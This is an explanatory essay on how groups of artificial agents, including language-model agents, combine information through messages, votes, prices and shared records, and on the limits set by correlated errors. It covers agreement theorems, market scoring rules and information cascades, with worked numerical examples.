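# How networks of artificial agents pool information, and what limits them

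## What an agent can learn from other agents

An artificial agent is a program that receives information, forms beliefs or predictions, and acts or reports on them. Examples include trading programs and assistants built on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Such an agent observes little of the world directly, so it relies on what other agents write to it, what it sees them do, the prices at which they trade and the records they leave. The study of how well groups combine scattered information began with voting in the eighteenth century and later moved into economics and statistics. Researchers developed most of the theory to describe people, but it also applies to programs when they meet the same assumptions.

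When a server starts to drop requests, one agent might read the network logs, another the hardware sensors, and a third the software's error reports. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) opens with a case of this kind. If four causes are equally likely at first (a flood of traffic, an overheating processor, a faulty software update and a failing disk), each agent can rule out one. The logs show ordinary traffic, which rules out the flood. The sensors show normal temperatures, so the processor isn't overheating. The error reports show the same errors before and after the update, so the update isn't the cause. Each agent still has three possible causes left and can't find the fault alone, but anyone with all three pieces of evidence would know that the disk is failing.

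Each agent here holds a private signal, which is evidence that only it has. Its prior belief is the probability it gives each cause before it sees that evidence, here a quarter. Its posterior belief is the probability afterwards, which is zero for the cause it has ruled out and a third for each of the others. Theorists usually also assume a common prior, meaning that agents would hold the same beliefs if they had the same evidence. Without a common prior, two agents could tell each other everything and still disagree if their evidence were less clear-cut than it is here.

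Information aggregation means reaching a belief or prediction as good as one agent could form with everyone's private signals. For the server, the agents' combined evidence is enough to name the disk with certainty. A vote would not achieve this, because it does not show which causes each agent has ruled out. If each agent guesses at random among its three remaining causes, two or more of them name the disk only 26% of the time, which is worse than the one-in-three chance of a single agent guessing alone.

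### Four channels

Direct messages can carry the most information, because an agent can state its evidence, where it came from and how far to trust it. But a message may take no effort to send and be impossible to check. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

An agent learns less from watching another agent's choices than from receiving its observations. If an agent that reads temperature sensors leaves the fans alone, the others can infer that the temperatures are probably normal, but they do not learn the readings. They also have to guess why it left the fans alone, since an agent with a broken fan control would do the same.

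Prices combine the views of many traders into one number. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes how this happens. A trader who thinks an asset is worth less than its price sells it, and the price falls. The others see the fall, try to work out what the seller knew, and combine that with their own signals before they trade. The same process works for questions in prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. How well this works depends on the traders' skill at interpreting each other's trades, because the price doesn't show why somebody sold.

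Shared records, such as logs, published forecasts and web pages, last and reach agents that never meet the writer. They also let many agents read the same source at once, so an agent that finds a claim on ten pages may have found ten separate observations or a single observation repeated on every page.

### Hayek's argument about prices

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) made the classic case for prices as a channel for information in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which argued against central planning. He argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy "never exists in concentrated or integrated form". Much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place. For example, a shipper knows which vessels are sailing half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. A planner cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because statistical totals lump together items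 that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be the ones that matter for the decision.

Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Users economise on it or turn to substitutes, whose prices then move too. Hardly any of these people know what happened, and it makes no difference to them which event it was. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network that sends each producer only the little information it needs.

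Hayek illustrated his argument with the tin example but did not prove that prices settle where a fully informed planner would set them. He thought the adjustments were probably never perfect. The example also shows a limit of prices, because the price of tin reflects how scarce it is but not why. That is enough for a manufacturer deciding how much tin to use this month. An investor deciding whether to open a mine needs to know the reason, since a short strike and an exhausted deposit call for opposite decisions.

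Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's premise. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. When only a manager can hold the local knowledge, the firm does better if that manager also controls the equipment the knowledge applies to. AI can turn much of that knowledge into data that headquarters can store and copy, and it can process far more data than a human planner. Once the knowledge can be transferred, the gains from coordination favour central control. They cite Walmart's analysis of sales data as an early case. The argument is reasonable, but it mostly addresses whether knowledge can be transferred. Somebody still has to send it, and a manager whose budget depends on the report has reason to slant it.

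The debate between Hayek and advocates of planning such as Oskar Lange helped economists to see institutions as ways of communicating, according to the Nobel Prize's *Speed read* on the subject. Leonid Hurwicz gave that idea a mathematical form in 1960. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* sets out his definition, in which participants send messages to each other or to a centre, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome. In this sense, an institution such as a market or a rating system is a set of rules for who may report, trade or vote and what they gain or lose by it.

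### The gain from numbers

Majority voting is the simplest institution to analyse. The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

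If three agents are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 11 agents the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. Less accurate agents need far larger groups to do as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* gives the group size at which the majority passes 80%: 17 if each agent is right 60% of the time, 71 at 55%, and 1,771 at 51%. If each agent is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

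The benefit of pooling judgments depends largely on agents making independent errors. Agents that never communicate can still err together if something else influences them all, such as a report they have all read or a method they have all learned. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) analyze a vote in which every voter sees the same body of evidence. As voters are added, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, but cannot rise beyond it.

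Suppose that many agents read the same web page, which points to the right answer in 90% of cases and misleads in the rest. Each agent is right 60% of the time when the page is correct and 40% of the time when it misleads. With 101 agents, the majority is right about 98% of the time when the page is correct and 2% of the time when it misleads, or about 88% overall. Adding more agents can raise overall accuracy to at most 90%, and it makes a wrong majority more likely when the page misleads.

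### The limit set by correlated errors

The same limit applies to agents that estimate a quantity and average their answers. Let each of n estimates have variance s², a measure of how widely its errors scatter, and let every pair of errors have correlation r. If r is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1 they are identical. The average then has variance

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The formula follows from splitting each agent's error into a part that all the agents share, with variance r·s², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging divides the variance of the individual parts by n, because they tend to cancel, but leaves the shared part unchanged. As n grows, the variance of the average falls towards r·s², which is what 1/r independent agents would achieve. If r = 0.2, for example, averaging any number of agents is no more accurate than averaging five independent ones.

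| Agents | Worth in independent agents at r = 0.2 | At r = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.6 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

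Language models can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they interpret a given text in nearly the same way, and their answers differ mainly because of randomness in generation. Agents that run different models but consult the same sources pick up the same mistakes. Models from rival developers are also much alike.

### How often language models err together

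*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, as did models with the same architecture in the larger set. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

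Models' wrong answers should match more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, these shared errors still hurt a group that relies on a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question about Colombian law picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one.

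Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judge whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so in the terms of the table above, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli calculated that independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

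The human annotators often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion, but Kohli's other results limit how much this can explain. On the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, and on a separate test with fixed correct answers they were equivalent to 2.0. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

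Combining models from different developers does little to reduce the errors they share. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different developers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on true-or-false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. This share depends on how often each model errs as well as on the correlation, so a less correlated partner can fail to reduce it if that partner makes more mistakes.

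Pairwise correlation can also make a large group look more reliable than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics and found that on 5.2% of the problems, every model failed. The pairwise correlations implied a rate of about 2%. Neither voting nor a router (a program that picks which model should answer) can bring the error rate below 5.2% on these problems. That estimate rests on 17 problems, so the exact rate is uncertain.

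Every model in these studies received the same question and the same text, so the correlations measure how similarly models interpret shared evidence. They do not show how agents would perform with different evidence, as in the server case, where the gain comes from combining facts that are spread across agents. Chen's ceiling does not apply there either, because agents that exchange evidence can reach an answer that none of them would have given alone. Giving agents different things to read looks like a more promising way to make them independent than using models from different companies, though these experiments did not test it.

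### Other limits, and the evidence for them

Correlated data would hold a group back even if communication were free and everyone honest. Four further limits apply to the communication itself.

- **Message size:** an agent that can send only a few bits must leave out part of what it knows.
- **Computation:** working out what a set of messages jointly implies may take more steps than an agent has time for.
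- **Distance:** a signal takes time to travel, so a remote agent always learns about the past.
- **Deception:** an informant who profits from the receiver's mistake has a reason to cause it.

Theorems, experiments and observations of deployed systems provide different kinds of evidence. A theorem holds for any agents that satisfy its assumptions, including agents nobody has built yet, but it cannot establish that real agents satisfy them. Galanis tested language models as traders in four market set-ups where, in theory, rational traders bring the price to the true value. The median price came close to that value in the two easier set-ups. In the hardest, the median price of the correct outcome was 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

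Experiments can measure such a gap because the researcher hands out the private signals and so knows what a fully informed agent would conclude. In tests by Li and colleagues, single models with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time, while groups with the same facts split among their members were right 30.1% of the time. The researcher can also change one condition and rerun the test. However, this control requires small, artificial tasks, and the results soon go out of date. Three months after the first markets, Galanis ran more with newer models, which did better in three of the four set-ups.

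Deployed systems face real stakes and adversaries. In May 2026 the trading platform Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. An observer of such a market can measure how accurate the prices were by comparing them with later outcomes, but rarely sees the private signals behind the trades. Without those signals, the observer cannot tell whether the prices failed to reflect good information or the traders had little to begin with.

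## Theorems on agreement and markets

Agents with different evidence often exchange only their conclusions, such as the probability each assigns to an event. Sending all the evidence may take too long, and a price is a single number that can't include it all. Since the 1970s, economists and computer scientists have worked out how much of the evidence these conclusions convey. Most of their theorems concern Bayesian agents, which revise their beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require, and most assume a common prior.

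### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that, as a matter of common knowledge, contains the truth. Agent A's evidence divides this set into parts. If A's posterior p for the event is common knowledge, A must hold that posterior in every part, so the probability of the event given the whole set is also p. By the same reasoning, if agent B's posterior q is common knowledge, the probability given the whole set is q. Since A and B share a prior, these are the same probability, and p equals q.

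Aumann's theorem assumes that the agents' posteriors are common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, described how they can become so. Two agents take turns announcing their current probabilities. After each announcement, the listener works out what the speaker could have seen to reach that probability, and revises its own. If each agent's evidence can take only finitely many forms, the two reach the same probability after finitely many steps.

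Suppose one of nine servers has failed, each equally likely to be the one, and servers 3 and 4 hold customer records. Two agents want to know the probability that the failed server is one of those two. Agent A knows which rack the failed server is in. The racks hold servers 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Agent B knows which power line it is on. The lines feed servers 1–4, 5–8 and 9. Server 1 has in fact failed.

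| Step | Announcement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 1/3 | Servers 7–9, since A would have announced 0 |
| 2 | B: 1/2 | Servers 5 and 6, since B would have announced 0 |
| 3 | A: 1/3 | Server 4, since A would now have announced 1 |
| 4 | B: 1/3 | Nothing more |

They agree on 1/3, which is also what they would believe if A had named the rack and B the power line. A announces the same figure at steps 1 and 3, but it rules out more possibilities at step 3 because B's announcement has changed what A would have said in other cases.

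In Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that it is 90%. Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. His new estimate will take hers into account, so if she expected it to be lower, she should already have lowered her own. The process therefore differs from a negotiation, in which each side gives some ground.

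An outsider also cannot easily tell from a list of announcements whether the agents are reasoning well. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that almost any finite sequence of announced probabilities could come from two rational agents, provided that when either agent is certain, the other agrees at once. Two matching announcements do not show that the exchange is over. In one of their examples, both agents announce 1/4, both repeat it, and then both move to 3/4, because the repetitions rule out cases in which the speaker would have been certain.

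The process requires each agent to know what the other might have seen. B can interpret A's message of 1/3 only because B knows how the racks divide the servers, and Aaronson notes that without such knowledge the messages would be useless. The length of the exchange is less of an obstacle, since Aaronson showed that the number of messages needed for near agreement does not grow with how much the agents know.

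The common prior is harder to defend, especially for programs from different developers. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a condition on the agents' track records. For example, when one agent predicts 70% just after the other has predicted 60%, the event should happen 70% of the time. If both agents meet this condition over a long series of predictions, they reach near agreement quickly in most cases. An agent can learn to meet it from past outcomes without knowing the other's prior or evidence.

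### Agreement without aggregation

Two agents can agree on a probability and still fail to combine what they know. Suppose that A and B each toss a fair coin in private, and the question is whether the coins landed differently. Whichever side A sees, B's coin has a 1/2 chance of showing the other side, so A announces 1/2. B announces 1/2 for the same reason. Neither announcement reveals which side the agent saw, so neither agent changes its estimate, even though their two observations together would settle the question.

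Two agents can agree on a probability that reflects none of what they have seen. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) call this a false consensus in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*. It satisfies Aumann's theorem because both posteriors are common knowledge and equal, and the theorem guarantees only that the agents' probabilities match.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such cases are mathematically rare. For almost every choice of prior probabilities, one step of their process takes the agents to the belief they would reach by sharing their evidence directly. For example, if B's coin is slightly biased and lands heads 51% of the time, A announces 49% after seeing heads and 51% after seeing tails. B can then work out A's coin from the announcement, and so knows the answer.

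That recovery depends on exact figures. If A rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, it announces 50% in both cases, and the information is lost again. The same happens if A's estimate is off by a point or two, as any practical forecast is likely to be. Cases close to the coin question are therefore a concern for agents that calculate imperfectly, even though exact failures are rare.

### When agreement does aggregate

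Kong and Schoenebeck found that false consensus cannot occur if the agents' signals are independent once the outcome is known. Several thermometers with separate faults meet this condition. Their readings tend to rise and fall together, but for a given true temperature, one thermometer's error does not help predict another's. The server with four possible causes of failure also meets the condition, because the cause determines what every agent sees.

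Their argument measures each signal by how much it would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the outcome, on average, given all the announcements so far. Information theorists call this quantity mutual information. Write W for the outcome, H for the announcements and Xᵢ for agent i's signal. If the signals are independent given the outcome, then

I(X₁, …, Xₙ; W | H) ≤ I(X₁; W | H) + … + I(Xₙ; W | H).

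The left side of the inequality is how much the agents could still learn by sharing everything, and the right side is the sum of what each signal would contribute alone. When the agents nearly agree, each contribution is at most a small amount ε, so the n agents could learn at most nε more by sharing. The inequality fails in the coin question because each coin alone provides no information, but the pair provides one bit, enough to settle a yes-or-no question.

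The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The exchange about nine servers violates it and still ends at the right probability. The condition also excludes some harmless cases, such as two agents that have read the same report and make the same errors.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, use a condition that allows shared reports. Signals must have diminishing returns, meaning that A's signal reduces an observer's prediction error less if the observer already has B's. Two copies of a report meet this condition because the second adds nothing. Accuracy here means closeness to the belief the agents would form with all their evidence, so agents who have all read the same misleading page can be accurate in this sense and still wrong.

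Diminishing returns must hold at every stage of the conversation, as one of their examples shows. A and B both see the result of a coin toss, and each also receives a private bit. After heads the two bits match 90% of the time, and after tails they differ 90% of the time. When asked how likely the bits are to differ, both agents answer 10% after heads and 90% after tails, so they agree at once. Returns diminish at the outset because most of the useful information is in the toss. Once the toss is public, only the private bits remain, and each is useless without the other.

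The bound on accuracy is loose because the theorem covers any conversation that ends in agreement. Frongillo and colleagues define ε as a quarter of the mean squared difference between the agents' estimates, and prove that the mean squared error is then at most 10ε^(1/3). To guarantee a typical error of 0.1 with this bound, the agents' probabilities would have to match to within about 0.00006. Under the same condition, the agents can get that guarantee just by exchanging their first estimates, rounded to the nearest tenth.

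In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the agents with the best model from a limited class that can use both agents' data, which is a lower target than everything the combined data could reveal. They proved that, under any common prior, the predictions that Bayesian agents agree on are at least as accurate as those of the best linear model, meaning one that adds up the inputs with fixed weights of limited size.

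The key requirement, called "weak learning", is that whenever a model with both agents' data can beat a constant guess, some model with only one agent's data can also beat it, even if only slightly. Linear models meet this condition, because a weighted sum cannot be informative unless at least one of its two parts is. A hospital could use the method with one program that reads scans and another that reads doctors' notes, and the two would exchange only predictions. The programs would not need a common prior, because one version of the method learns from a long series of cases.

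This guarantee holds for the coin question but doesn't help there, because the best linear model of whether two fair coins differ is the constant 1/2, and the agents match it by agreeing on 1/2. The result is most useful where each agent's data contributes its own part to the answer, as when regional sales add up to a national total. Even then, one exchange of predictions may not be enough. Collina and colleagues constructed a case in which the best predictors are all linear, but nobody could recover the best joint prediction from the agents' first two predictions alone.

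### The logarithmic market scoring rule

A market price can replace the announcements. Unlike the agents above, traders want money, so the payments must make trading on their honest beliefs the most profitable choice.

A scoring rule pays a single forecaster according to the probability they gave to what actually happened. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, combined scoring rules with betting markets. In a market scoring rule, an automatic market maker always quotes a price, and each trader may change it. The trader receives the score of the new price minus the score of the old one. In the logarithmic version, the score is a constant b times the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome.

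Traders can also buy contracts from the market maker, which comes to the same thing. Suppose one contract pays 1 if an event happens and another pays 1 if it does not, and that traders have bought q₁ and q₂ of them in total. The market maker keeps a running total called the cost function:

C(q₁, q₂) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

A trader pays the increase in C that its purchase causes. The price of the first contract is the rate at which C rises as traders buy it:

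p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

Suppose b = 100 and nobody has traded yet. The price is 0.5, and C is 100 ln 2, or about 69.3. To raise the price to 0.8, a trader must buy 100 ln 4 contracts, or about 138.6. This raises C to 100 ln 5, or about 160.9, and the trader pays the difference, about 91.6. If the event happens, the contracts pay about 138.6 and the trader gains about 47. Otherwise, the trader loses the 91.6.

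The trader does best on average by moving the price exactly to its own belief. For a trader who believes the probability is 0.8, the choices compare as follows.

| New price | Gain if the event happens | Loss if it does not | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33.6 | 51.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 47.0 | 91.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | 58.8 | 160.9 | 14.8 |

The market maker's total loss depends only on the starting and final prices, not on how many people trade. If one trader moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 and another moves it from 0.8 to 0.9, the market maker pays them the same total as it would pay one trader who moved it from 0.5 to 0.9. Since the final price cannot exceed 1, the market maker can lose at most 100 ln 2, or about 69. If the price ends on the wrong side of 0.5, the market maker makes a profit.

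The constant b sets both the size of the subsidy and the cost of moving the price. With b = 10, every figure above shrinks to a tenth. The operator then risks only 7, but a trader can earn very little from good evidence, and anyone can push the price to a misleading level for a small sum.

Kong and Schoenebeck proved that a trader's expected payment equals b times the information it reveals, measured as the mutual information defined earlier. Suppose a trader has a report that is right 80% of the time, whichever outcome it predicts. If the market price is 0.5, the trader earns 19.3 on average by revealing the report. A second trader, whose report is equally accurate and has independent errors, expects only 12.6 if it trades after the price has moved to 0.8, because the two reports partly duplicate each other.

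Traders therefore have a reason to trade early when their evidence overlaps, and to wait when their signals are useful only in combination. In the coin question, A can earn nothing from its own coin alone, but if B makes its coin public, A can move the price to 0 or 1 and collect 69. Kong and Schoenebeck confirmed an earlier result that trading at once is an equilibrium when signals are independent given the outcome, and that waiting is an equilibrium when signals are independent without conditioning on it, as the two coins are. In an equilibrium, no trader can do better by changing only its own strategy. The analysis assumes that traders may hide information but do not try to mislead.

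### Separable securities

Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov call strategic trading a key obstacle for theories in which prices come to reflect traders' information. A trader with private information has to consider how its own trades affect the price, so it may trade slowly to avoid revealing what it knows, or trade against its information at first to mislead others.

*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) showed that strategic trading does not prevent aggregation for many securities. If a security is separable, then in every equilibrium its price approaches the value implied by the traders' combined information as trading nears its end. Ostrovsky assumes a finite number of possible states of the world and traders who share a common prior and care only about their expected profit. The result holds under a market scoring rule and in a more traditional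 model in which some people trade for reasons unrelated to information.

A security is separable if there is no prior and no price such that every trader, whatever it has seen, values the security at that price while the security's true value is still uncertain.

A contract that pays 1 if both coins land heads is separable. With fair coins, its price starts at 1/4. The contract is worth 1/2 to A if A has heads and 0 if A has tails, so A's trade reveals its coin, and B can then move the price to 1 or 0. Changing the prior does not prevent this, because a trader with tails always values the contract at 0. A trader with heads would value it at 0 only if it thought two heads impossible, and then the contract's value would already be certain.

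The same reasoning applies to any contract that pays in one state of the world and in no other. An earlier version of Ostrovsky's paper, *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets With Strategic Traders* (2009), describes another class of separable contracts, whose value is the sum of the traders' signals. One example is a contract that pays 1 for every coin that lands heads.

A contract that pays 1 if the coins differ is not separable. If the coins are fair, A and B each value the contract at 1/2 whatever they have seen, so neither has a reason to trade at that price. Ostrovsky proved that for every non-separable security, there is some prior and some equilibrium in which the market fails to pool the traders' information. The market may still succeed under other priors.

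Separability works because some trader can profit whenever the price is uninformative. A market scoring rule limits traders' total earnings, so profit opportunities of a fixed size cannot recur forever. In equilibrium these opportunities must shrink toward zero, and for a separable security this can happen only as the price approaches the fully informed value. This result describes the limit and does not specify how close the price will be after, say, three rounds of trading.

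Changing the contracts can sometimes solve the problem. A and B could trade four contracts, one for each combination of heads and tails, instead of a single contract on whether the coins differ. Each of the four is separable, and adding the prices of the two mixed combinations gives the probability that the coins differ. But the number of contracts doubles with each added coin, so twenty agents with one coin each would need more than a million.

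Separability also depends on who knows what, so an operator who does not know how the evidence is spread cannot check whether a contract is separable. If A could see both coins, the contract on whether they differ would become separable, since A would disagree with any price except 0 or 1. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) note in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* that even small changes in the traders' private information can destroy separability.

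Real traders do worse than the theorem predicts. In 664 experimental markets with human traders, prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information (Page and Siemroth 2021, cited by Galanis). The language models that Galanis tested traded separable securities, so their failures came from how they traded and not from the design of the securities. Galanis and co-authors also showed in 2024 that traders who dislike unknown probabilities can prevent prices from aggregating information even when the security is separable.

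### The no-trade theorem

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey raised a more basic difficulty in 1982. Suppose that traders share a common prior and have no reason to trade except their private information. A trader would offer to buy a contract for 0.6 only if its evidence suggested that the contract was worth more, so the owner should refuse to sell. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, two rational traders whose willingness to trade is common knowledge cannot both expect to gain, for much the same reason that they cannot agree to disagree. Private information alone therefore produces no trade, and the price never reflects that information.

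On ordinary exchanges, people have other reasons to trade. Some want insurance against a loss, some need cash, and some overrate their own judgment. Informed traders profit at their expense. Economic models usually represent these people as "noise traders", whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value. But a market set up to answer one narrow question, with a few programs as traders, may not attract any such traders.

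A subsidised market maker removes the difficulty because it trades at its quoted price even though it loses on average to better-informed traders. The traders as a group can now make money, so a trader with good evidence no longer has to find another trader willing to lose. In the example with b = 100, the first trader with an 80% reliable report expects to gain 19.3 from the market maker. The operator is in effect buying information, and knows its maximum loss in advance.

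### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all information when information is costly. If the price already revealed everything that anyone could find out, nobody would pay for research, since reading the price is free, and without research the price would have nothing to reveal. A 2018 study by Weller, cited by Galanis, provides some evidence of this effect in practice. It found that algorithmic trading can reduce information gathering, so that prices reflect less about the underlying assets.

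A subsidy partly answers this objection, because the market maker pays the trader who first brings new information to the price. Suppose that traders can buy 80% reliable reports, with independent errors, for 10 each, and that b is still 100. At a price of 0.5, a report earns its buyer 19.3 on average, so somebody buys one and moves the price to 0.8 or 0.2. At either price another report earns 12.6 on average, so somebody buys that too. If the second report contradicts the first, the price returns to 0.5 and a new report is again worth buying. If it agrees, the price reaches 0.94 or 0.06, and traders stop buying reports because another would earn only 4.5 on average, less than the 10 it costs.

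The market therefore settles at about 94% confidence, although more reports would make it more accurate. To make another report worth its cost at that price, the operator would have to set b above 221, which would raise its largest possible loss to about 153. No fixed subsidy can bring the price to certainty, because each new report is worth less as the price nears 0 or 1 but costs the same. The operator must also choose b before it knows how much the information will cost.

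Galanis and Mikhalishchev proved a more encouraging result for markets where traders can buy signals in every period. As the cost of signals falls, trading aggregates information for nearly all securities, whatever the traders knew at the start. In the coin question, for example, a trader who has seen one coin would pay up to 69 to look at the other when the price is 0.5, because the trader could then move the price to the right answer. If a look costs less than that, the price can reach the right answer even though the traders could not get it there with their own coins alone.

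## Theorems on networks that pass on only conclusions

Traders in a market all see one price and can trade again when it moves. In many networks, by contrast, each agent acts only once. It reads what a few earlier agents concluded, adds its own evidence and passes on a conclusion. If that conclusion leaves out some of the evidence, nobody can recover it from the conclusion alone (the data processing inequality), so a later agent has to see that evidence again. How much the network learns therefore depends on who hears whom, and in what order.

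### Information cascades

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of agents that act in turn and see earlier choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work that followed. In the simplest model, each agent chooses between two options after seeing all earlier choices but none of the evidence behind them.

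Suppose a software update is equally likely to be safe or faulty, and agents decide one after another whether to install it. Each agent first runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, independently of the other tests. It then chooses the option that is more likely to be right, or tosses a coin if both are equally likely.

The first agent follows its test, so its choice reveals the result. The second agent makes the same choice if its own test gives the same result. If the results differ, they cancel out and the second agent tosses a coin. Suppose both agents installed the update and the third agent's test reports a fault.

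If the update is safe, the first agent installs it with probability 0.7. The second then installs it with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × ½, or 0.85, so both install it with probability 0.595. If the update is faulty, both install it with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½), or 0.195. Two installations are therefore 3.05 times as likely for a safe update as for a faulty one. The third agent's test result is only 2.33 times as likely for a faulty update as for a safe one. Together, this evidence makes the update 57% likely to be safe, so the third agent installs it.

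The third agent would have installed the update whatever its test had shown, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its choice. The fourth is then in the same position, and so is every agent after it. This is an information cascade, a run of choices in which each agent follows earlier choices regardless of its own signal.

If the first two agents choose differently, their tests must have disagreed, and the third agent starts afresh. Each new pair of agents has a 79% chance of making matching choices, so the chance that ten agents pass without starting a cascade is about 1 in 2,400. A cascade is right with probability 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or 75.3%, which means that about a quarter of cascades are wrong. For tests of accuracy p, the formula is

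p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

A cascade of any length is less accurate than a majority vote among three agents that can't see each other's choices.

| Accuracy of each test | Accuracy of a cascade | Majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.2% | 64.8% |
| 70% | 75.3% | 78.4% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 94.0% | 97.2% |

If agents published their test results as well as their choices, later agents would become almost certain of the truth. But each agent in a cascade is acting rationally when it ignores its own contrary test. Following that test would make it wrong 57% of the time, and only later agents would benefit from learning the result.

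Giving one agent better evidence can make the group less accurate. If the first agent's test is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70% accurate, every later agent copies the first, and the group is right 71% of the time, compared with 75.3% when every test is 70% accurate. According to the Talmud, judges on the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits this effect. Some overconfidence can also help. If every test were 70% accurate and agents followed their own whenever the evidence was balanced, two matching choices would reveal two matching results, and 84.5% of cascades would be right.

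Cascades are also fragile. If somebody publishes one extra test result, also 70% accurate, that contradicts the cascade, the evidence from earlier choices becomes weak enough for the next agent to follow its own test again. A cascade that has lasted a thousand agents breaks as easily as one that has lasted three, because the later choices added no evidence.

The loss occurs because the choices are coarse. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider agents that pick a number between 0 and 1 and are penalized by the square of its distance from the truth, where 1 would mean the update is safe. If agents could pick any number, each would report its exact probability, later agents could work out its test result, and no cascade would form. Adding an option does not always help. When agents can pick only 0 or 1, and follow their own test result in a tie, the eventual squared error averages about 0.16.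 Adding ½ raises it to 0.25, because the first agent now picks ½ whatever its test result is and every later agent copies it. With five evenly spaced options, the error falls below 0.04.

Banerjee's version shows that unlimited options do not always help either. Its agents look for one exact number and gain nothing from coming close, so copying an earlier agent, which may have found the number, is better than picking something near it.

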